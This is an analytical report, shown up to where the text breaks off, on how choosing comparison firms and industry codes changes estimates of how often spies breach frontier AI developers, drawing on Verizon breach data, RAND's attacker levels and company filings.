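# Choosing comparison firms to estimate how often AI developers are breached by spies

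## Why the choice of comparison firms changes the estimate

Reference class estimation assigns a probability to an event at one organisation by counting how often the event has happened at similar organisations. Computer security analysts use it for events too rare for any one company to have a useful record, such as state-sponsored intrusions, in which a group working for a government gains unauthorised access to a firm's systems. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are examples), have a particular need for the estimate. Foreign governments have obvious reasons to want their models and research, and the yearly probability of an intrusion is an input to any risk model that weighs the cost of extra security against the harm it would prevent.

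The developers' own history is too short to estimate that probability from. Analysts measure exposure in firm-years (one firm observed for one year), and five developers observed for four years provide only 20. If nobody had found a state-sponsored group inside any of the five in that time, the range of plausible rates would still be too wide to set a budget on. A true rate as high as one intrusion per seven firm-years would produce such a clean record about one time in twenty, and a rate of one per thousand would produce it nearly always.

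So analysts use data from a group of comparison firms, called the reference class. They first work out the group's base rate, which is how often spies breach firms in that group per firm-year, and only then consider anything particular to the firm they are studying. A frontier developer could reasonably belong to several groups, each with its own base rate, because it publishes software, runs a research laboratory, rents or operates large data centres, and in some cases sells to defence ministries.

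### The outside view

The argument for using other firms' breach records comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For an AI developer, singular information includes the quality of its security team, the layout of its network and the vetting of its staff, while distributional information is the breach record of other firms. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

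Their example was a building that finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and planners who consider the mishaps one by one tend to miss this. The same applies to intrusions. If a security team lists 20 independent ways into its network and gives each a 1% chance per year of working, its estimates imply an 18% chance that at least one works, though probably nobody on the team had that figure in mind.

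Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to treat the case as one of many and ask how such cases usually go. They called this the "external approach", and later writers call it the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) named the opposite habit the inside view and traced overly optimistic forecasts to it.

An AI developer is an unusual target, but other firms have faced the same kind of attacker. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest yearly Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecoms company Verizon, lists among the events of 2025 a state actor's long-term access to the development environment of F5, a networking company, and the theft of F5's source code. A developer's staff may still object, with some reason, that no other company resembles theirs. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, have almost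 no relevant distribution behind them, but they also warned that detailed knowledge of a case can hide the relevance of other cases.

The recommendation depends on choosing the reference class properly. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the outside view's spectacular accuracy in forecasting one of his own projects a fluke. He defended the method on the more general ground that it indicates where the ballpark is "if the reference class is properly chosen".

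That condition matters most when the individual case is hard to predict. In Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, a forecaster starts from the class average and moves towards their own impression of the case only as far as the outcome is predictable. If the outcome can't be predicted at all, the best guess is the class average. A security team's view of its own defences is probably a poor guide to espionage, because the adversary works to stay hidden. If so, the estimate has to stay close to the class average, and an error in choosing the class carries over almost in full.

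### The reference class problem

The philosopher John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), pointing out that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when one class contains the other. For example, large software firms are a better match for a large software firm than software firms in general. But the advice does not help in choosing between classes that only partly overlap.

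Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, state the overlapping case exactly. Take an individual *e*, an outcome *F*, and two classes *S₁* and *S₂* that both contain *e*, where neither class lies wholly inside the other. The problem arises whenever

Pr(*F* | *S₁*) ≠ Pr(*F* | *S₂*).

An AI developer can be compared with software publishers or with research laboratories. An analyst with enough data could precisely measure how likely a member of each group is to suffer a state-sponsored intrusion within the year, and still have no single probability for the developer.

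Roth and Tolbert borrow an illustration from the philosopher Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person there who is both. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if one treats him as a member of the crowd, 33% if one treats him as a Canadian and 10% if one treats him as a scout. (The totals happen to give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make ten payers only if he is in both groups, so he must have paid. Breach statistics seldom allow a check of that kind.)

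Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that rivals to the frequency theory of probability, including those that treat probability as degree of belief, face versions of the same problem. He proposed treating conditional probability as basic. On that view, "the probability of an intrusion at this firm" is incomplete until a condition is added, such as that the firm is a software publisher. This may resolve the philosophical puzzle, but a planner who has to enter one number in a risk model must still decide which condition to use.

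In practice, choosing comparison firms means trading off the number of cases against their similarity to the AI developer. Roth and Tolbert describe a life insurer that wants to estimate the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within the year. If everyone in the comparison class must be identical to Alice, the class is empty. If the insurer relaxes that requirement, it can define "like Alice" in many ways, which lead to different mortality rates. Kahneman and Tversky discuss the same trade-off in forecasting a book's sales. Other books by the same author are the natural comparison, but the new book may be unlike anything the author has done before. Hardcover novels in general provide plenty of data but are too varied. They thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

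For an AI developer, the author's earlier books correspond to its own incident history, and hard-cover novels to companies in general. The compromise is the sector slice, the part of a breach dataset that covers one industry. Verizon tells readers to start with their own industry, size and region in its report, then adjust for evidence about their own firm.

Statistics can sometimes settle the choice. According to a University of Kent blog post, Cheng proposed in 2009 that lawyers choose between reference classes by formal model selection, chiefly with Akaike's Information Criterion, a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. Roth and Tolbert offer a further method for forecasters who make many predictions. When two models disagree about a large group of cases, the forecaster can use the outcomes in that group to identify at least one wrong model and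 correct it. An insurer with 10,000 corporate policies can do this, but the method does not help a planner at one AI developer, who has only one case.

### What the breach datasets contain

Analysts can draw on three large collections of breach records, all of which can be sorted by North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) code. These codes range from two digits for a broad sector to six for a specific industry. Verizon defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline is therefore an incident but usually not a breach.

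The 2026 DBIR covers more than 31,000 incidents, over 22,000 of them breaches, from Verizon's reporting year of 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contribute records, including police forces, forensic firms, insurers and one frontier developer, Anthropic. Verizon translates the records into VERIS, a common coding scheme for who did what to which asset, and usually groups victims by two-digit NAICS code. For most sectors it reports an espionage share, the percentage of recorded breaches with espionage as a motive. This percentage excludes breaches of unknown motive, and one breach can count under two motives. Contributors remove anything that would identify a victim, so outside analysts cannot regroup the records into their own classes.

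The VERIS Community Database (VCDB) is the open counterpart to the DBIR. It began in July 2013 with about 1,200 incidents from the US health department, attorneys general, media reports and press releases, according to the announcement quoted in *The VERIS Community Database* (Dissent, 2013). Volunteers code each case from public documents alone and record the victim's official name where they know it, so an analyst can build a custom comparison class. The coding rules count a single phished password as a disclosure of data, so some of the "breaches" are very small. Verizon chooses most cases at random but deliberately adds healthcare and "priority" cases, so an analyst comparing sectors has to correct for that. The DBIR also uses VCDB data, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it may appear.

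The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), known as IRIS, mainly uses a database of more than 150,000 incidents that Zywave, formerly Advisen, compiles from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Cyentia, a research firm, counts incidents per organisation over rolling 12-month windows and fits a statistical model to estimate the probability, for each NAICS sector, that a typical firm has at least one incident in a year. Nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide, so Cyentia uses the number in the database as the denominator. This leaves out firms with no recorded incident, which raises the estimated probability. The disclosures and filings usually contain little information about who the attacker was.

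### The usual calculation

None of the three datasets contains the number a risk model needs. The DBIR and the VCDB consist of victims only, so they yield shares and no yearly probability. Verizon warns against confusing the two: ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches in the 2026 edition, but a firm does not thereby have a 48% chance of a ransomware attack, because the percentage covers only organisations that suffered a breach, noticed it, and had it reported. HALOCK Security Labs and the Center for Internet Security met the same limit when they built a risk score on the VCDB. They named the score "expectancy", as they explain in Verizon's *Appendices* (2024), because it has no time frame and a probability needs one. IRIS does have a yearly probability, but it lacks motives. The usual calculation therefore joins the two kinds of figure:

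yearly probability of an espionage breach ≈ yearly probability of a breach × espionage share

Multiplying a firm's annual chance of a breach by the share of breaches that are espionage is an approximation that works when breaches are rare. Suppose a firm suffers breaches independently at an average rate of λ per year, and a share *s* of them are espionage. The chance of at least one espionage breach in a year is then 1 − e^(−λ*s*). With λ = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2, this is 1.98%, and multiplying gives 1.90%, which is close enough. A very large company might have two breaches a year. Its chance of at least one breach is 86%, so with the same *s* multiplying gives 17%, but the correct answer is 33%.

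The two factors also don't match when they come from different sources. IRIS counts incidents of every sort, including system failures and denial-of-service attacks, while Verizon's espionage shares are shares of breaches. Whether the product of the two factors is at least a lower bound depends on which breaches go unrecorded.

Even with perfect records, an analyst would still have to choose a class of comparison firms. Suppose the analyst could justify comparing an AI developer with either research laboratories, because the developer's most valuable asset is unpublished research, or software publishers, because it earns its money from software. The figures below are invented.

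| | Research laboratories | Software publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms observed for four years | 500 | 2,500 |
| Firm-years | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Breaches | 200 | 800 |
| Breaches per firm-year | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Espionage breaches | 40 | 40 |
| Espionage share | 20% | 5% |
| Espionage breaches per firm-year | 0.020 | 0.004 |

The developer has about a 2% chance of an espionage breach each year if it is classed as a research laboratory, and about a 0.4% chance if it is classed as a software publisher. Over five years, the chances are roughly 10% and 2%. The two classes suffer breaches at nearly the same rate, so most of the fivefold gap comes from the share of breaches that are espionage. That share also deserves the most attention in real data, because it ranges from 1% in mining to 71% in utilities in the 2026 DBIR.

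With 40 espionage breaches in each class, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 1.4% to 2.7% for the laboratories and from 0.3% to 0.5% for the publishers. The intervals do not overlap, and larger samples would narrow each one without closing the gap between the two estimates.

The developers' own record also could not be used to choose between the two classes any time soon. The chance of no espionage breach in 20 firm-years is 67% at the laboratory rate and 92% at the publisher rate, so a clean record would be only slight evidence for the lower rate. At the laboratory rate, that chance would fall below 5% only after about 150 firm-years, or 30 years for five companies.

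## Define the event and the features comparison firms must share

"Breached by spies" can mean at least three events at an AI developer, and each has its own rate. The broadest is any espionage breach, in which a state-sponsored group obtains some of the developer's data, even if only one employee's mailbox. A narrower event is persistent access to research systems, in which the group spends weeks or months inside the machines staff use to write training code and run experiments. The narrowest is theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A government with the weights and enough computers could run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

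Mixing up these events can distort the estimate more than choosing the wrong comparison firms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer suffers 0.02 espionage breaches a year, that three in ten of them lead to persistent access to research systems, and that one in five of those ends with stolen weights. The yearly rates are then 0.02, 0.006 and 0.0012, or one event about every 50, 170 and 830 years. A planner who used the rate for any espionage breach to model the harm from stolen weights would overstate the risk about 17 times. In the earlier invented example, the choice between research laboratories and software publishers made only a fivefold difference.

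The event also determines which firms are relevant. Almost any company with email can help estimate the rate of mailbox theft, but only companies whose main asset is a file are useful comparisons for theft of model weights, and there are far fewer of them.

These events can happen separately. A bribed engineer could copy the weights without any intruder lingering in the research network. An intruder could also spend months there without anyone confirming that data left, which Verizon would class as an incident rather than a breach. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, also separates theft of weights from theft of algorithmic secrets, the recent research insights that make training more efficient. He measures the secrets in kilobytes of text and the weights in terabytes, and says that stealing the secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth. However,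 his own figures, 1 kilobyte against 2 terabytes a month, give a ratio of two billion.

The most practical event to estimate is the broadest one, in which at least one state-sponsored group obtains data belonging to the developer in a given year, whether or not anyone notices. Firms in other industries have been breached this way often enough to leave a record, but almost none of them have model weights to steal. An analyst interested in weight theft can multiply the rate from comparison firms by the chance that a breach leads to the theft of weights, and should base that chance on the developer's own network and defences.

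Even the broad event doesn't quite match the data, because the espionage motive in VERIS, the coding scheme behind the DBIR, also covers competitive advantage. An employee who takes files to a rival company can therefore add to a sector's espionage share with no government involved.

### Whose intrusions count

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a report on securing model weights, and sorted attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it. Dean restates them with budgets and durations:

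| Level | Typical operation | Budget up to | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | $1,000 | Days |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Weeks |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | $1 million | Months |
| OC4 | Standard operations by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | $10 million | A year |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Several years |

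State-sponsored intrusions are mainly OC4 and OC5, but these levels grade the operation rather than its sponsor, and an intelligence agency can also send a cheap phishing email. It therefore makes sense to count intrusions by sponsor. This rule includes a stolen password if the thief worked for a government, and excludes even a million-dollar ransomware attack if a criminal gang carried it out.

The levels are more useful for judging which state operations a borrowed rate covers. OC5 operations are rare, according to RAND, and their secrecy makes them hard to defend against. They are probably also hard to find in a breach dataset, so a rate taken from other firms mostly measures operations at OC4 and below. RAND also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. If that is still true, the chance of an OC5 theft depends almost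 entirely on whether a state decides to attempt it, and the record of ordinary companies is weak evidence about that decision.

RAND's report also has scores from 1 to 5 for how feasible each of 38 attack methods is at each level. These are not yearly rates, because each score describes one operation against an average technology company with basic security. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain.

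To turn such a score into a rate, an analyst would need the number of attempts. Dean's version of the levels puts OC4 operations at over 100 a year worldwide, but nobody has published the share aimed at frontier AI developers. If 1% of 100 operations were aimed at five developers, each would face an attempt about once every five years, while at 10% each would face two a year.

### The features that drive the rate

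A recorded rate of espionage breaches is roughly the product of three quantities:

recorded breaches per firm-year = attempts per firm-year × chance that an attempt succeeds × recording probability

The recording probability is the chance that a breach is detected, reported and entered in the dataset. Two groups of firms can have the same recorded breach rate even when their true rates differ. If each firm in one group faces two attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and a 40% recording probability, the true rate is 0.10 breaches per firm-year and the recorded rate is 0.04. If each firm in another group faces an average of half an attempt a year, with a 10% chance of success and an 80% recording probability, the true rate is 0.05 but the recorded rate is also 0.04. Comparison firms should therefore resemble AI developers on the features that affect the number of attempts, the chance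 of success and the recording probability. Seven features seem to matter most.

**The value of the secret to a state** drives how often spies try to steal it. Model weights are valuable because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model costs less than half a cent. Those figures are now old, and developers have since committed far larger sums. By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Much of that capacity will serve customers, so the total overstates the cost of producing a model, but a thief avoids paying whatever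 part of it goes into training.

The models may also be worth more to a rival government as they become able to speed up AI research. In the filing that Rijo describes, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Eight days later it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

**Whether a thief can copy the secret as a file** affects both how often spies try and how often they succeed. A spy who steals a jet engine's drawings still has to learn how to make the engine. A spy who steals weights needs only computers and the model's architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to remember. The size of the weights offers some protection, since an unusually large transfer is easier to spot, but not much against a patient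 thief. Dean's 2 terabytes, spread evenly over a month, comes to about 6 megabits per second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. Developers also cannot take their models offline, because customers use them over the internet.

**Size and revenue.** Larger firms report more breaches, and they have more employees to deceive and more machines to keep updated. AI developers are hard to match by size because they grow so fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Adding Rijo's third-quarter figure to the half-year total gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, over 800 times the total for 2023.

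An analyst matching firms by size would need a different group for almost every year of Anthropic's history. Anthropic's early years are also weak evidence about its present risk. In 2023 it had the revenue of a mid-sized software company. By September 2026 it had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year. A foreign government may want some of those customers' data as much as it wants the model weights, and in that respect Anthropic resembles a large law or consulting firm.

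**Suppliers and cloud exposure.** Each supplier that holds a developer's data or runs its software is another way in, and AI developers depend unusually heavily on suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter capefearadvisors, also lists capacity in two SpaceX data-centre clusters at $1.25 billion a month, a twenty-year lease on a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, and a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave reported at $6.8 billion.

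Any computer that runs a model has to hold its weights, at least in encrypted form. RAND recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, which is harder with so many hosts. Some hosts, such as Google and SpaceX, also develop frontier models, so one intrusion at Google's cloud could expose both Google and Anthropic. As a result, five developers observed for four years provide less statistical information than 20 unrelated firm-years would.

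Higher security spending should lower the chance that an attempted breach succeeds, but matching firms on it can mislead. Firms that expect attacks spend more, and firms that spend more on monitoring find more of the breaches they have. A firm with a large security budget may therefore have a high recorded breach rate even if its spending prevents some breaches.

AI developers have plenty of money for security. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Time is probably the tighter constraint. RAND thought in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop and deploy, and it found that developers had not yet fully implemented even its urgent recommendations, such as programmes against insider threats. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic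 could reliably stop OC2 attempts to steal their weights but not OC3 attempts, and that Google might be able to stop OC3 attempts. These estimates are one forecaster's judgements from two years ago, but they suggest that developers with as much money as large technology companies were defended only as well as much younger ones.

**Foreign staff and sites.** Governments also recruit insiders. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. An employee whose relatives live under a coercive government may be easier to threaten, and an office abroad is subject to local law and exposed to local intelligence services. Nationality is a crude proxy for these risks, because a government can also bribe its rival's citizens. The number of people with access is at least as important.

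Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer worked with model weights in 2024 and that about 0.5% of staff were passing secrets to a foreign power, which implies five people. He took the percentage from the number of spies among senior staff on the Manhattan Project. The project is a debatable reference class because its spies included people who volunteered out of political conviction.

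Developers work in different places. Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco and Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in London.

A **duty to report** affects the probability that a breach is recorded, but not the true rate of breaches. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. Private companies have no such duty to the public. Most have to notify people whose personal data they lose, but a theft of research code might not trigger that notice.

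AI developers are moving from the private group to the listed one. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been public for years. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to 30 September, shows that its shares trade on Nasdaq as SPCX. Anthropic applied to list on the same exchange in October with its *Form S-1* (2026). If more breaches come to light after these listings, part of the increase will be due to disclosure rather than more spying.

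### How industry codes place AI developers

Breach datasets group firms by industry code, so the features above help only if the codes reflect them. The SEC gives each company a four-digit code from the Standard Industrial Classification, an older system than NAICS, and uses it partly to decide which office reviews the company's filings. Anthropic filed in October under 7372, prepackaged software, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) has the same code. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) has 7370, a general code for computer programming and data processing. The codes for the other four companies below come from the SEC's public filing database, and the last column gives the nearest NAICS match.

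| Company | SEC code | Meaning | Nearest NAICS sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7372 | Prepackaged software | Information (51) |
| Microsoft | 7372 | Prepackaged software | Information (51) |
| Alphabet | 7370 | Computer programming, data processing | Information (51) or Professional (54) |
| Meta | 7370 | Computer programming, data processing | Information (51) or Professional (54) |
| SpaceX | 7370 | Computer programming, data processing | Information (51) or Professional (54) |
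| Amazon | 5961 | Catalogue and mail-order retail | Retail (44-45) |

Industry codes place six companies that train large AI models in as many as three sectors. SpaceX builds rockets, sells launches to the US military and now includes the AI developer xAI, yet it has the same code as Alphabet. Amazon's code groups it with retailers.

NAICS groups businesses by how they produce what they sell. A software publisher spends heavily on the first copy of a program and distributes further copies for almost nothing, as a newspaper or film studio does. Software publishing (513210) is therefore in the Information sector. A custom programming firm (541511) sells its staff's skill to one client at a time, much as an engineering or law firm does, so it is in Professional, Scientific and Technical Services. Commercial research laboratories (5417) are in that sector for the same reason.

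An AI developer sells access to one model to millions of people, adapts models for large clients, and employs researchers whose work might bring in no revenue for years. It could therefore reasonably be classified under Information, based on its revenue, or under Professional, based on its research.

Chipmakers have their own code, 334413, but it falls within Manufacturing (31-33) because the classification treats etching circuits on silicon as making a physical product. Most breach reports use the two-digit level, which puts chip factories in the same sector as bakeries and furniture makers. Official statisticians have disagreed about how to classify companies such as Nvidia, which design chips and pay others to make them, but the SEC's code for Nvidia is semiconductors.

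NAICS has no code for defence contractors because it classifies businesses by what they do, regardless of who their customers are. A company's missile plant falls under guided missiles (336414), its shipyard under shipbuilding (336611) and its consultants under professional services. The national security code (928110) is for government bodies, such as the armed forces. An analyst who wants a list of defence contractors has to build it from other evidence, such as contract awards.

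The NAICS codes in US contracting records would not establish which industry an AI developer belongs to, because the contracting officer chooses a code for each purchase according to its main purpose. A developer could sell the government software licences under one code and research under another.

### Breaches at parents and hosts

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and xAI is part of SpaceX, so an analyst has to decide when a breach of the parent counts as a breach of the AI developer. This decision can change the estimate severalfold. If a parent has ten divisions, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of an espionage breach, the parent as a whole has a 9.6% chance. An analyst who attributes every breach in the group to its AI division would estimate that division's risk at nearly ten times its true level.

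An analyst can also make the opposite error and overlook a relevant breach. If a dataset classifies breaches by the parent company's industry, a theft from Amazon's AI researchers would appear under Retail, and an analyst studying software companies would miss it.

The target event is a state-sponsored group obtaining the developer's data, so the natural rule is to count a breach against the firm whose data the intruder took. Satellite designs stolen from SpaceX would not count against xAI, but a stolen employee password would if it gave the intruder access to xAI's files. If Google hosted Anthropic's weights and spies took them from a Google data centre, the theft would count against Anthropic, and also against Google if Google lost data of its own.

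Public reports often name only the parent company, so it is unclear whether the breach counts under the rule. An analyst can then calculate the rate with and without these doubtful breaches and report both results. The denominator has to follow the same rule, so if only breaches of AI divisions count, a conglomerate with one AI division contributes one firm-year per year, whatever its size.

### Scoring the four candidate classes

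The grid below scores four candidate classes by how closely a typical member resembles a frontier AI developer on each feature. The scores are judgements of similarity, so "high" on security spending means that the typical member's spending is similar to an AI developer's, not that it spends a lot. Adding up the scores would be misleading because the features do not matter equally. A state decides whether to attack mainly based on what it wants, so the value of the secret probably deserves the most weight.

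The semiconductor and defence classes resemble AI developers in why a state would attack them. The Information class is closer in how the attack would work, since its members also keep their secrets as files and depend on cloud suppliers. Professional services falls between the two, but the class is so varied that the score for a typical member does not reflect some very close matches, especially research laboratories.

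| Feature | Information (51) | Professional services (54) | Semiconductor firms | Defence contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the secret to a state | Medium. Telecoms and major software firms are prime targets, but most publishers are not. | Medium. Research laboratories hold valuable secrets; most accountants do not. | High. Governments compete openly for advanced chips. | High. Weapon designs have direct military use. |
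| Copyable as a file | High. Source code is ready to use once copied. | High. Research data and client documents copy easily. | Medium. Chip layouts copy, factory know-how does not. | Medium. Drawings copy, production skill does not. |
| Size and revenue | Medium. The class includes the largest technology firms and many tiny ones. | Low. Most members are small. | High. Leading firms have revenues in the tens of billions of dollars. | Medium. A few giants depend on thousands of small suppliers. |
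| Suppliers and cloud exposure | High. Many members run on the same few clouds. | Medium. They use clouds, but seldom at this scale. | Medium. They rely on outside factories and design-software vendors. | Low. They keep the most sensitive work on restricted networks. |
| Security spending | Medium. Large members have similar budgets and more mature defences. | Low. Small firms have little to spend. | Medium. They have large budgets and long experience of industrial spying. | Low. Government contracts dictate much of it. |
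| Foreign staff and sites | High. Large members recruit and operate worldwide. | Medium. Global consultancies do; local practices do not. | High. Engineers and factories are spread across several continents. | Low. Clearances and export rules restrict who can work on secret projects. |
| Duty to report | Medium. Large members are listed, most others are private. | Low. Many are private partnerships. | High. Most leading firms are listed. | Medium. Large ones are listed, but reports to the Pentagon usually stay confidential. |

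## What the information, professional services and manufacturing slices show

An analyst who classifies AI developers by industry code will usually take a rate from the Information sector or from Professional, Scientific and Technical Services. Manufacturing is a third candidate, because it contains the chipmakers. The table gives each sector's breaches and espionage share from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Each edition covers the twelve months through October of the previous year. The last two columns give rough counts of espionage breaches (breaches times espionage share) and all other breaches.

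| Sector | Edition | Breaches | Espionage share | Espionage breaches | Other breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2024 | 602 | 14% | 84 | 518 |
| Information | 2025 | 784 | 36% | 282 | 502 |
| Information | 2026 | 1,099 | 16% | 176 | 923 |
| Professional | 2024 | 1,314 | 6% | 79 | 1,235 |
| Professional | 2025 | 1,147 | 17% | 195 | 952 |
| Professional | 2026 | 2,558 | 5% | 128 | 2,430 |
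| Manufacturing | 2024 | 849 | 3% | 25 | 824 |
| Manufacturing | 2025 | 1,607 | 20% | 321 | 1,286 |
| Manufacturing | 2026 | 2,713 | 15% | 407 | 2,306 |

The shares are too unstable for an analyst to rely on any one edition. Information's share was 8% in the 2023 edition, then 14%, 36% and 16% in the next three. Chance can't explain the drop from 36% to 16%, since the 95% intervals are about 32% to 40% and about 14% to 18%.

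The ranking of sectors is no steadier. In the 2025 edition, Information had the second-highest espionage share of the sectors Verizon reported on, after utilities. In the 2026 edition it was eighth, behind sectors such as agriculture, entertainment and retail. Retail's share rose from 1% to 9% to 19% over the three editions. An analyst who chose the retail sector because Amazon's SEC code belongs to it would have had the lowest of these estimates in 2024 and the highest in 2026.

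### More spying or more records

A sector's espionage share can fall because spies broke into fewer firms, or because the dataset gained more breaches of other kinds. Manufacturing is the clearest example of the second cause. Its share fell from 20% to 15% between the 2025 and 2026 editions, even though the rough count of espionage breaches rose from 321 to 407, because other breaches grew faster. Verizon attributes most of the sector's growth in breaches to ransomware.

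In Information, espionage breaches fell by about 106 and other breaches rose by about 421. Espionage's share of breaches would have dropped from 36% to 23% if only the other breaches had changed, and to 26% if only the espionage breaches had. The added non-espionage records therefore explain at least half of the fall in the share. They explain more of it in Professional, where other breaches rose from 952 to 2,430, which alone would have cut the share from 17% to about 7%.

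The jump in the 2025 edition had a different cause. In Information, espionage breaches more than tripled between the 2024 and 2025 editions, while other breaches hardly changed. In Manufacturing, espionage breaches rose about thirteenfold. A rise that large in one year looks more like a change in who supplied the records than an increase in spying, though spying may well have increased too. Verizon said the overall rise in espionage was partly due to changes in its contributors.

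The shares also depend on how much ransomware data Verizon includes. Ransomware gangs publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so records of their attacks are plentiful. For the 2025 edition, Verizon used only a sample of its ransomware data to keep it from overwhelming everything else. The 2025 data contain about 1,370 espionage breaches among 8,045 breaches of known motive, or 17%. Doubling the ransomware data would have added roughly 4,700 financially motivated breaches and lowered the espionage share to about 11%, even though the number of espionage breaches stayed the same. In the 2026 edition, Verizon acknowledged that ransomware may be overrepresented.

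Across all sectors, the number of breaches with a known motive that were attributed to espionage rose from about 1,370 to about 2,360 between the two editions, even though their share fell from 17% to 13%. The increase was in other industries, such as utilities, where the rough count tripled from 141 to 424. The published figures don't show whether spies shifted from software and telecoms firms to power and water companies, or whether the coverage of Verizon's contributors shifted that way.

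### Unknown and mixed motives

The rough counts are also weak because the table applies each share to all of a sector's breaches, including those of unknown motive. Verizon knew the motive in 66% of breaches in the 2025 edition and 80% in the 2026 edition. If those proportions held in Information, the sector had about 186 known espionage breaches in the 2025 edition and about 141 in the 2026 edition, a fall of 24%, compared with 38% using the table's counts.

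The proportions probably did not hold exactly, because sectors differ. In public administration, Verizon calculated its 2026 motive percentages from only 1,201 of 2,410 breaches. Many of the rest were probably accidents, such as letters sent to the wrong address, which have no motive. Multiplying the 33% espionage share by all 2,410 breaches gives 795, but only about 396 had a known espionage motive.

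Breaches with two motives also make the editions harder to compare. In the 2025 edition, 78% of Information breaches had a financial motive and 36% had an espionage motive. These add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the breaches had both motives, and at most 22% were espionage without a financial motive. In the 2026 edition, the figures are 84% and 16%, so possibly no breaches had both motives. The share of breaches that were espionage without a financial motive may therefore have fallen much less than the total espionage share, which dropped from 36% to 16%.

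The target event includes state-sponsored theft for any motive, and Verizon found that state-sponsored actors had a financial motive in about 28% of their incidents. For example, North Korea's remote workers use stolen identities to get jobs at foreign companies, mostly to earn wages for the government. Researchers cited by Verizon have seen them move towards AI jobs. If one of them copied files from an AI developer, the theft would count as a state-sponsored intrusion, but someone coding the case might record only a financial motive.

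The share of breaches by state-affiliated actors would match the event more closely than the espionage share, but the two are similar. They are 15% and 14% for Information in the 2024 edition, and about 14% and 13% for all sectors in the 2026 edition. Mixed motives therefore add less error than the changes in contributors do.

### American firms and information firms

Verizon also sorts breaches by the region of the victim, and this produces a direct clash. An American AI developer that belongs to the Information sector is in a class with a 16% espionage share. It is also in Northern America, where the share is 3%. The regional figures for the three editions are:

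| Region | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 1,877 breaches, 4% | 2,867 breaches, 9% | 8,426 breaches, 3% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 6,005 breaches, 6% | 5,321 breaches, 18% | 6,060 breaches, 27% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 523 breaches, 25% | 1,374 breaches, 34% | 2,855 breaches, 36% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Not reported | 413 breaches, 27% | 718 breaches, 11% |

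This is the overlap that Roth and Tolbert describe. The natural answer is to use American information firms, but Verizon does not publish that cell. An analyst can estimate it by assuming that being an information firm changes the odds of an espionage motive by the same factor in every region:

odds(American information firm) ≈ odds(Northern America) × odds(Information) ÷ odds(all breaches)

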